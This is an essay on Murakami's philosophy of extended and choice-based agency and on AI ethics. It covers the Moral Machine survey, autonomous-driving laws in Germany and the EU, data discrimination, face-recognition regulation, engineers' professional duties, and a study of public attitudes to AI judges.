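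### From extended minds to extended agents

MADL requires a list of agents before it can assign duties, and R1 and R2 are easy to list. In *Reconstructing Agency from Choice*, Murakami (2023) looks for a definition of an agent that does not assume that there is one agent per body or that agents are human.

The inspiration is the extended mind, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. In their example, a man named Otto looks up a museum's address in his notebook, while other people would remember it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because the information in it plays the role of a belief. *Persons and the Extended-Mind Thesis* (2013) quotes their line "There is nothing sacred about skull and skin". Under their parity principle, a process outside the head counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head.

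Murakami adapts this into a "parity principle of agency". Under this principle, part of the world is part of the process of our agency when we act if it functions as though it were in our mind and we accept it without hesitation. A trained musician plays as though body and instrument were one. Similarly, people learn to use phones, cars and railways until reaching a destination becomes trivial, even though they do not own or fully control the railway.

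This is looser than the original principle, which asks how people would classify a process if it took place in the head, whereas Murakami relies on how readily people accept it in practice. Critics of the extended mind can object that a useful thing need not be part of its user. As Wilson (2013) explains, they accept that surroundings can causally influence thinking, but hold that thinking itself depends only on what is inside the individual. A railway helps to cause a passenger's arrival, but if the train hits someone, nobody blames the passenger. So even if the train is part of the passenger's agency, that does not settle who is responsible.

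Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* that AI tools that extend users' thinking can either enhance or diminish users' moral agency.

Omissions give Murakami a stronger reason to separate agency from bodies. A regulator that knows a drug is harmful and leaves its approval in place has done something without any movement, and someone who stays silent in a conversation may have too. A theory built on choices handles such cases easily because doing nothing is one of the options.

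Murakami also rejects the way the philosopher Yasuo Nakayama builds extended agents. Nakayama's 2013 theory starts with atomic agents, which contain no smaller agents, and adds tools and other agents to them. Murakami replies that agency is "non-well-founded", meaning that tracing what an agent depends on may never reach a bottom level. For example, a company might depend on its trading software, which depends on settings that the staff choose, and the staff might depend on the software's reports. Murakami argues that even a human body may not be an atomic agent, since people cannot directly control their cells or gut microbes.

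This objection shows that the assumption that there are atomic agents needs an argument, but it does not refute the assumption. Two musicians playing a duet depend on each other, and each can still be an atomic agent. Murakami needs agents that are *parts* of each other, and Nakayama's theory of parts and wholes allows this only if they are the same thing. A month after Murakami's paper, Nakayama published *A Four-dimensionalist Theory of Actions and Agents* (2023), which revised the 2013 theory because it had not explained joint action well enough. The new version still requires every agent to be atomic or to contain an atomic agent.

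### An agent as a series of choices

Murakami's alternative begins with a tree ⟨T, <⟩, where T is the set of moments and < means "earlier than". The definitions are:

- A **choice** at a moment m is a partition of the pairs ⟨m, h⟩, where h is a history through m.
- A **choice set** at m is any set of choices at m, and may be empty.
- A **choice frame** is ⟨T, <, C⟩, where C collects the choice sets for all the moments.
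- An **agent** is a series of choices along a history, and a fragment of an agent is a series along an unbroken stretch of one.

In Murakami's logic, a "choice" is the full set of options available to an agent, and the history determines which option the agent took. Ordinary STIT logic starts with a set of agents and assigns each one a partition at every moment, whereas Murakami starts with the partitions and constructs agents from them.

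In Aiko's tree, the choice between posting and burning is P = {{h1, h2}, {h3}}, leaving out the m0 in each pair. At m1, the sorting machine's choice is Q = {{h1}, {h2}}. Let each moment also have a blank choice, which puts all the moment's histories in one cell, for anyone who can make no difference there. This gives four series along h1. Aiko is P followed by a blank, and the machine is a blank followed by Q. The series P, Q is a larger agent, made up of Aiko and the machine, that gets the letter to its reader. The last series is blank throughout.

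To evaluate such agents morally, *Moral Evaluation over an Extended Agency* (Murakami 2021) adds a preference order over the options in each choice, based on the value of each possibility. The paper aims to cover groups that include both people and artificial persons, as well as temporary groups. For example, neighbours who pass buckets along a line to put out a fire could form an agent for an hour.

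The definition is very permissive. Aiko's choice at m0 followed by a stranger's choice in Osaka an hour later is also a series along a history, though nobody would call it an agent. Murakami holds that people must share a view of which series make up a person, which brings back the social agreement of the 2016 talk. The formal part of the 2023 paper is also only a sketch. According to its introduction, an agent will be a system of interdependent components, and two agents will be identical if their components correspond step by step. But the definitions include neither components nor a dependence relation, so they do not yet support the case against Nakayama.

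### Regret

Suppose a stranger reads the letter, as on h2, and Aiko thinks, "I should have burned it." On Murakami's definition, "I" refers to a series of choices along h2, so whoever burns the letter on h3 is a different agent. Murakami's own example of this problem is a woman called Hanna who should have left her heavy shoes at home. Murakami accepts that the definition alone would make such statements meaningless.

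Murakami answers that there are two ways to identify a person. In the causal world, a person is a series of choices on one history. In the "world of reason", where people justify what they do, agents on different histories can count as the same person, so one can ask what that person should have done.

The answer works, but it restores much of what the definition removed. In ordinary STIT logic, Aiko is the same agent on all three histories from the start. In Murakami's version, her identity across histories comes from how people reason about her, and the paper gives no rule for which agents to group together.

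The definition could explain part of regret without this step. Aiko's series on h2 includes the choice P, and one option in P is to burn the letter. "I should have burned it" could therefore mean that one of her choices contained a better option, which requires no second Aiko. This reading would not cover thoughts about what she would have done afterwards.

### Copies

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined surgeons dividing a patient's brain and transplanting each half into a different body. Two people wake up, both with the patient's memories and character. Murakami says this simply creates two agents with an identical initial fragment, but does not say whether they are on one history or on two.

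Parfit's two survivors must be on the same history. A moment takes in the whole world at an instant, so two people who are alive at the same time share their moments, and a history through those moments contains them both. Separate histories are alternatives, of which at most one happens. Parfit's survivors could therefore meet each other, but the Aiko who posts the letter can never meet the Aiko who burns it.

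Murakami's definitions allow for this, because a choice set can contain more than one partition. In an invented example, the survivors, Left and Right, each decide whether to move to Sapporo. There are four histories: both move (*a*), only Left moves (*b*), only Right moves (*c*), or neither does (*d*). Left's choice is {{*a*, *b*}, {*c*, *d*}} and Right's is {{*a*, *c*}, {*b*, *d*}}. If both move, two series of choices run along *a*, identical up to the operation and different after it.

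The method distinguishes copies only by their options. If both survivors fell into a permanent coma straight after the operation, neither would have any options, so their two series would be the same and they would count as one agent under the definition, although a doctor would count two patients. Identical delivery vans would also count as one agent if they were switched off in a depot from the day they were built, but as separate agents if they were on different roads.

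The shared past also raises a moral question. If the patient had borrowed money before the operation, the decision to borrow would belong to both Left and Right. The definition does not determine whether each owes the full sum, half of it or nothing.

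## Rights, institutions and the duties of AI professionals

Murakami discusses which rules society should make for machines most fully in their autumn 2023 lecture at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a large public research institute. The slides, *人工知能の倫理の現状* (The current state of AI ethics), are mostly short notes. In them, Murakami argues that institutions should keep people out of situations where every choice is wrong, and that there are problems nobody should try to solve technically.

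### The trolley problem and double effect

Murakami thinks that people who call the trolley problem "hard for AI" understate the issue. They read the problem as a case where maximizing a single gain function leads to bad moral choices. Such a function assigns each outcome a number, and the best act is the one with the highest number. If each death counts as −1, diverting the trolley scores −1 and leaving it alone scores −5. But in a variant by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, the same arithmetic favors pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, which most people think would be wrong.

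The doctrine of double effect separates the two cases. In Murakami's summary, agents are responsible for the consequences they intend, but not for side effects they merely foresee. A bystander who diverts the trolley foresees a death but doesn't need it, since the plan would still work if the side track were empty, whereas someone who pushes the man needs the trolley to hit him. Murakami calls the doctrine a compromise that resolves the conflict for the person at the scene.

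The traditional doctrine is stricter than this summary because it also requires the good result to be important enough to justify the harm. Without that condition, a factory owner who knowingly poisoned a river could escape responsibility by saying the only aim was to make paper.

### Three objections to the Moral Machine

Murakami's main target is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened in June 2016. It shows visitors a self-driving car that is about to kill someone and asks them to choose between two outcomes. In one scenario, the car can hit three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside.

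Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, including age, sex, fitness and social status. Respondents most strongly preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The young were spared 49 percentage points more often than the old, though this preference was much weaker in the group of countries that includes Japan.

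In her slide on the survey, dated November 2016, two years before these results, Murakami objected that the website was collecting data to train systems that judge people by their personal attributes. Awad and colleagues say they wanted to start a worldwide conversation, and they warned policymakers against treating answers from a self-selected sample as final. But Murakami's suspicion had some basis. Three of the survey's authors also worked on *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), which used answers from 1.3 million people to train a program that could choose in new dilemmas. They offered it as a demonstration, not as software for real cars.

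Murakami also objects to the psychological burden on participants and notes that the study needed ethics review beforehand. According to the published methods, MIT's review board approved it. This answers her procedural point, but the paper does not give the date of approval or report whether choosing whom to kill distressed participants.

The last objection is that the survey rests on a misreading of the trolley problem. Murakami holds that the whole point of the problem is that one cannot choose, so asking people to choose is meaningless. This is doubtful as history, since Philippa Foot, who introduced the problem in 1967, thought the driver of a runaway tram clearly should steer towards one person instead of five. Her puzzle was why a judge may not likewise frame an innocent person to stop a riot that would kill five.

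Still, some experimental evidence counts against forcing the choice. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the survey's format had produced the apparent preference for unequal treatment. When they let people choose to have cars treat lives equally, most did. Awad and colleagues published a reply in the same journal, but the result suggests many Moral Machine visitors ranked lives only because they could not decline.

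### Keeping people out of impossible choices

Murakami takes their alternative from the German Ethics Council, a body of 26 philosophers, religious figures, doctors and scientists that advises the government and parliament. On Murakami's account, the council puts maintaining the legal order above achieving the greatest collective gain. People lose trust in laws they cannot obey, so the state should prepare institutions and operating rules that do not force anyone on the spot into an ethically impossible choice. Besides the trolley problem, Murakami mentions the allocation of ECMO machines, which add oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body and were scarce during the COVID-19 pandemic.

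In the ECMO example, a health ministry can buy more machines and arrange transfers between hospitals, so that fewer doctors have to choose between patients. If the machines still run out, a written rule moves the decision from the doctor to whoever wrote the rule. Murakami's argument works best for measures that prevent the dilemma, but the slides do not distinguish these from rules for resolving it.

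Murakami's main legal example is a ban on using sex, ethnicity and other personal attributes as criteria in self-driving cars, which they describe as moving from Germany to the EU. The ban began with the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a body appointed by the German transport ministry and separate from the Ethics Council. Rule 9 of the commission's 2017 report prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age. As Awad and colleagues point out, this conflicts with survey respondents' strong preference for saving the young, but the rule leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many.

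The commission could only make recommendations. The binding rule came with the German government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), which became law that July. Kleemann and Arzt (2021) explain in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* that the law was meant to allow level 4 driving, in which a car needs no human driver within a defined area. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act now requires such cars to put human life first. If a car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. The EU adopted a similar rule for fully automated vehicles in August 2022, so Murakami was right about where regulation was heading.

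These laws do not remove the dilemma, because a car whose brakes fail may still be unable to avoid hitting either a child or an old man. The law spares engineers from deciding how much a life is worth at each age, but it also requires the car to reduce harm, which is a limited kind of maximising.

### Rights and discrimination by data

Murakami fears a "new totalitarianism" (新全体主義). They define totalitarianism as justifying violations of individual rights by the benefit to the whole, and conclude that using AI and data science only to maximise that benefit is totalitarian if it violates rights. This definition is much broader than the usual one, in which a state tries to control every part of life. Under Murakami's definition, a democratic welfare office could be totalitarian if it let an algorithm cut off some eligible families because the algorithm also caught many false claims.

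The label is contestable, but the argument depends only on the weaker point that some people can lose badly even when the total rises, and so need separate protection. Murakami does not say how strong that protection should be. On state surveillance, the slides present two positions for the audience to choose between. The first is to accept harm to some citizens and foreigners for the safety of the majority, and the second is to limit surveillance to protect everyone's freedom.

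Rights also limit Murakami's theory that a society can make something an agent by agreement. In the lecture, Murakami rules out agreements that violate rights, such as an agreement to mistreat a minority, but does not explain where rights get their authority if not from agreement.

People can also lose out without anyone intending it. Murakami's classic example is a road tunnel too low for buses, which shuts out people who cannot afford cars. Murakami connects this with the social model of disability, which treats difficulty taking part in society, not just the body, as the core of a disability. On this model, a building with steps and no ramp helps to disable a wheelchair user.

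Murakami applies the same idea to databases and calls it "discrimination by data". People who design and collect data can reintroduce and strengthen discrimination that already exists in social institutions. For example, some Japanese people use a name other than their registered one, and their passports show it in brackets. Murakami reports that this causes trouble abroad because passport data standards do not provide for brackets. The international standard for the machine-readable lines of a passport allows only capital letters, digits and a filler character, so a border official may see a name printed in the passport that is missing from the scanned data. Japan's vaccination certificate app had a similar fault, as it could handle these names on domestic certificates but not on travel certificates.

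The passport standard probably affects Japanese women most, though nobody designed it to disadvantage them. At the time of the lecture, Japanese law required married couples to share a surname, and in about 95% of couples the wife changed hers. Many women kept using their earlier name at work. Better software could store both names, but it would not change the marriage law that created the need for two. This supports Murakami's claims that solving such problems sometimes means changing the institution and that technologists should at least know when they are contributing to discrimination.

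Murakami argues that cost is no longer an excuse for keeping bad data fields, and cites at least 15 countries whose passports allow an X as well as male and female. Choosing data fields is a political decision as well as a technical one. The United States was one of those countries, but it stopped issuing X passports in January 2025, and that November the Supreme Court let the government enforce the change while a lawsuit continued.

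### Face recognition

Face recognition shows why better data may not be enough to prevent harm. Murakami notes that American systems were trained mainly on white men's faces and made more errors with everyone else. Chinese systems were trained on more Asian faces and could tell them apart better, which also made them useful for identifying ethnic minorities and supporting assimilation policies. A more accurate system can therefore do more harm, and only a rule about its use can prevent that.

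The slides list American restrictions from 2019 and 2020 and present several as covering private businesses, but only Portland's did. San Francisco and Boston restricted their own city governments, and New York State's moratorium covered schools. Murakami adds that the movement later settled for partial regulation.

Murakami contrasts two European cases of face recognition in schools. In 2019 the Swedish regulator fined a school for using it, because pupils could not freely refuse and their consent was therefore invalid. In 2021 schools in Scotland introduced it to speed up canteen payments. About 97% of parents agreed, but in January 2023 the British regulator still concluded that the local council had probably broken data protection law.

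European law is now stricter than when Murakami spoke. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for abducted people, preventing an imminent attack and finding suspects in serious crimes. It also bans building face databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet, and using biometric data to infer someone's race or political opinions.

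Japan has no comparable ban, and Murakami criticises its rules as loose. Its privacy law treats facial feature data as personal information, so businesses must specify what they will use it for but do not generally need consent to collect it. In July 2021 the railway company JR East began using face recognition to look for certain people, including some who had served prison sentences for serious crimes on its network. It dropped former prisoners from the system that September after press coverage, not because a court or regulator ordered it to. Japan's 2025 law on AI promotes the technology and has no penalties. In January 2026 the privacy regulator published plans to make businesses disclose more about their use of facial data and to make it easier for people to stop that use, but they did not include a general ban.

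Murakami asks whether the EU will keep accepting Japan's data protection as adequate, and notes that Switzerland left Japan off its list of approved countries. The omission is weak evidence about face recognition, because such lists are based on a country's data protection as a whole. The EU approved Japan in 2019 and upheld the decision in April 2023, a few months before the lecture.

### What technologists owe

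Murakami distinguishes the ethics of technology from the ethics of technologists. The ethics of technology deals with conflicts that arise when society starts using an invention. Ethicists describe the problem and formulate a norm. Lawyers then check whether existing law covers the case and, if not, draft new law based on the norm. Germany's driving rule followed this process, from Rule 9 in 2017 to the act of 2021.

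The ethics of technologists covers how researchers and engineers should do their own work. It overlaps with business ethics and professional ethics, and its aim is for the research community to govern itself. An engineer can satisfy it by reporting results honestly and still build a system that society should forbid.

Murakami describes a profession as a group to which society entrusts work because other people lack the knowledge to do it. Its members must therefore know what they may and may not do. Doctors have had a code since the Hippocratic oath, and those who break it can lose their membership of the medical association or even their licence. Murakami says that informatics has no complete professional ethics like this, despite its enormous effect on society, and that legislation is urgently needed.

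Informatics has codes of ethics, including one that the Information Processing Society of Japan adopted in 1996 and the JSAI guidelines of 2017. But anyone may write software, so there is no licence to revoke, and a learned society can do little more than expel a member. Murakami does not say whether informatics should introduce licensing. It would be difficult to apply to AI, because hundreds of people may build a model and thousands more may adapt it, whereas a doctor treats a particular patient.

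Murakami also cites a review of 41 clinical trials of machine-learning systems, which found that none met every item of CONSORT-AI, a checklist for reporting such trials. The checklist appeared only in September 2020, after some of the trials had finished. Journals have more power than a checklist alone because they can reject papers. The slides cite 2022 guidance from the publisher Springer Nature, whose editors ask authors to consider harm to whole groups of people, including those who took no part in the research.

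Japanese engineers were still discussing their duties in December 2025, when the Japan Federation of Engineering Societies held a symposium on the ethics of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. One speaker approached the subject as an extension of information ethics.

### Teaching

If professionals need to recognise these problems, they have to learn how. The final report of Murakami's 2015–2018 project on the singularity and responsibility recommended analysing moral dilemmas in more detail for each group of school learners. It left classifying the dilemmas by educational level to future work, so the proposal is untested.

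Murakami also taught the subject in autumn 2023 at Rikkyo Second Stage College, a programme for people aged 50 and over. The syllabus begins with the philosophy and social history of science. One session covers the ethics of science and the ethics of scientists, the same distinction as in the AIST lecture. Later sessions discuss AI in medicine and work.

Murakami's graduate school at Rikkyo University opened in 2020 as the first in Japan devoted to AI. The university's course guide, *2026年度履修要項* (2026), requires doctoral graduates to combine technical ability with a high ethical sense and knowledge of law. The corresponding list for master's graduates does not mention ethics. The omission is notable if ethics is part of professional competence, as Murakami holds, because many people enter the industry with a master's degree.

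### A student's study of AI judges

Toshihiro Urahigashi, a doctoral student supervised by Murakami, has studied what the public would accept from AI in criminal justice, partly through philosophy cafés. NIRA's *The Expansion of Philosophy Cafes Throughout Japan's Local Communities* (2025) traces these public discussions to Paris in 1992. For an earlier study, *Questions and Public Responses related to Social Acceptance of AI* (2024), Urahigashi, Hinode and colleagues, including Murakami, let visitors drop in at any time of day and leave their opinions. Whether people thought AI could be conscious had no significant effect on their attitude to AI replacing human workers.

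In the 2025 study, Urahigashi found that 56.7% of café participants supported AI judges in general. Support fell to 11.7% for cases where people expect a judge to show empathy, such as those involving a defendant in poverty. Participants were more favourable in cases of wrongful conviction, where they valued consistency and careful fact-finding. For the death penalty and other irreversible decisions, they wanted to know who would be responsible, however accurate the AI was. Urahigashi concludes that courts should divide work between AI and humans by type of case, with a human making the final decision in the most serious ones. The project report does not give the number of participants, and people who attend philosophy cafés may not be typical of the public.

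Other Japanese research also suggests that acceptance depends on the circumstances. *Psychological Features of Dispute Content and Public Acceptance of AI*, by researchers at Kansai University and Osaka University, examines how acceptance varies with the type of dispute and people's personalities. Osaka University (2026) reports that AI judges in an experiment using trial videos gained trust and acceptance when they behaved empathetically. The 11.7% figure may therefore partly reflect how people imagine an AI judge would behave. But if courts could raise it just by making the software sound kinder, acceptance would be a poor test of whether defendants get justice.

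The other part of Urahigashi's study analysed about 670,000 comments on YouTube crime videos. It scored each comment by how closely it resembled items from psychological questionnaires on fear of crime and support for harsh punishment. A statistical model then estimated separately whether a comment received any likes and, if so, how many. Both fearful and punitive comments tended to attract more likes, which could make them more visible. Urahigashi acknowledges that one year of data from one platform cannot establish the cause. Text similarity is also a rough measure, since "I am not afraid of crime" may closely resemble a questionnaire item about being afraid.

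This result matters because Murakami relies on social agreement. If likes make the most frightened and punitive opinions look like the majority view, a government that follows online opinion may mistake those opinions for social agreement. A café discussion gives people time to consider particular cases, and Urahigashi's participants changed their answers a great deal when they did.

### Rights and utilitarian logic

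Murakami can consistently defend rights after axiomatising a utilitarian logic, because working out what follows from a theory does not commit anyone to it. The logic gives each possible world a single number, but that number need not measure happiness. It could be 1 for every world where nobody's rights are violated and 0 for every other world.

Such a scale would fit part of the AIST lecture. Suppose a regulator can approve either a road layout on which cars can always stop in time or one on which some cars will inevitably hit someone. If the safe layout leads only to worlds worth 1 and the other only to worlds worth 0, the regulator ought to choose the safe one. A driver on the dangerous road may have only two options, both worth 0, and the logic then forbids neither. It cannot express Murakami's thought that both are wrong, because it does not allow an agent to have two conflicting duties,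 but it can show that someone else, here the regulator, should have acted earlier.

The fit is worse if the numbers count violations. If each violated right counts as −1, an official following the logic could have to frame one innocent person to prevent five other injustices. The philosopher Robert Nozick called this approach a "utilitarianism of rights" and argued that rights should limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. Murakami's criticism of maximising the benefit of the whole points towards Nozick's view, but she does not say in the lecture whether protecting the rights of many could ever justify violating one person's rights.
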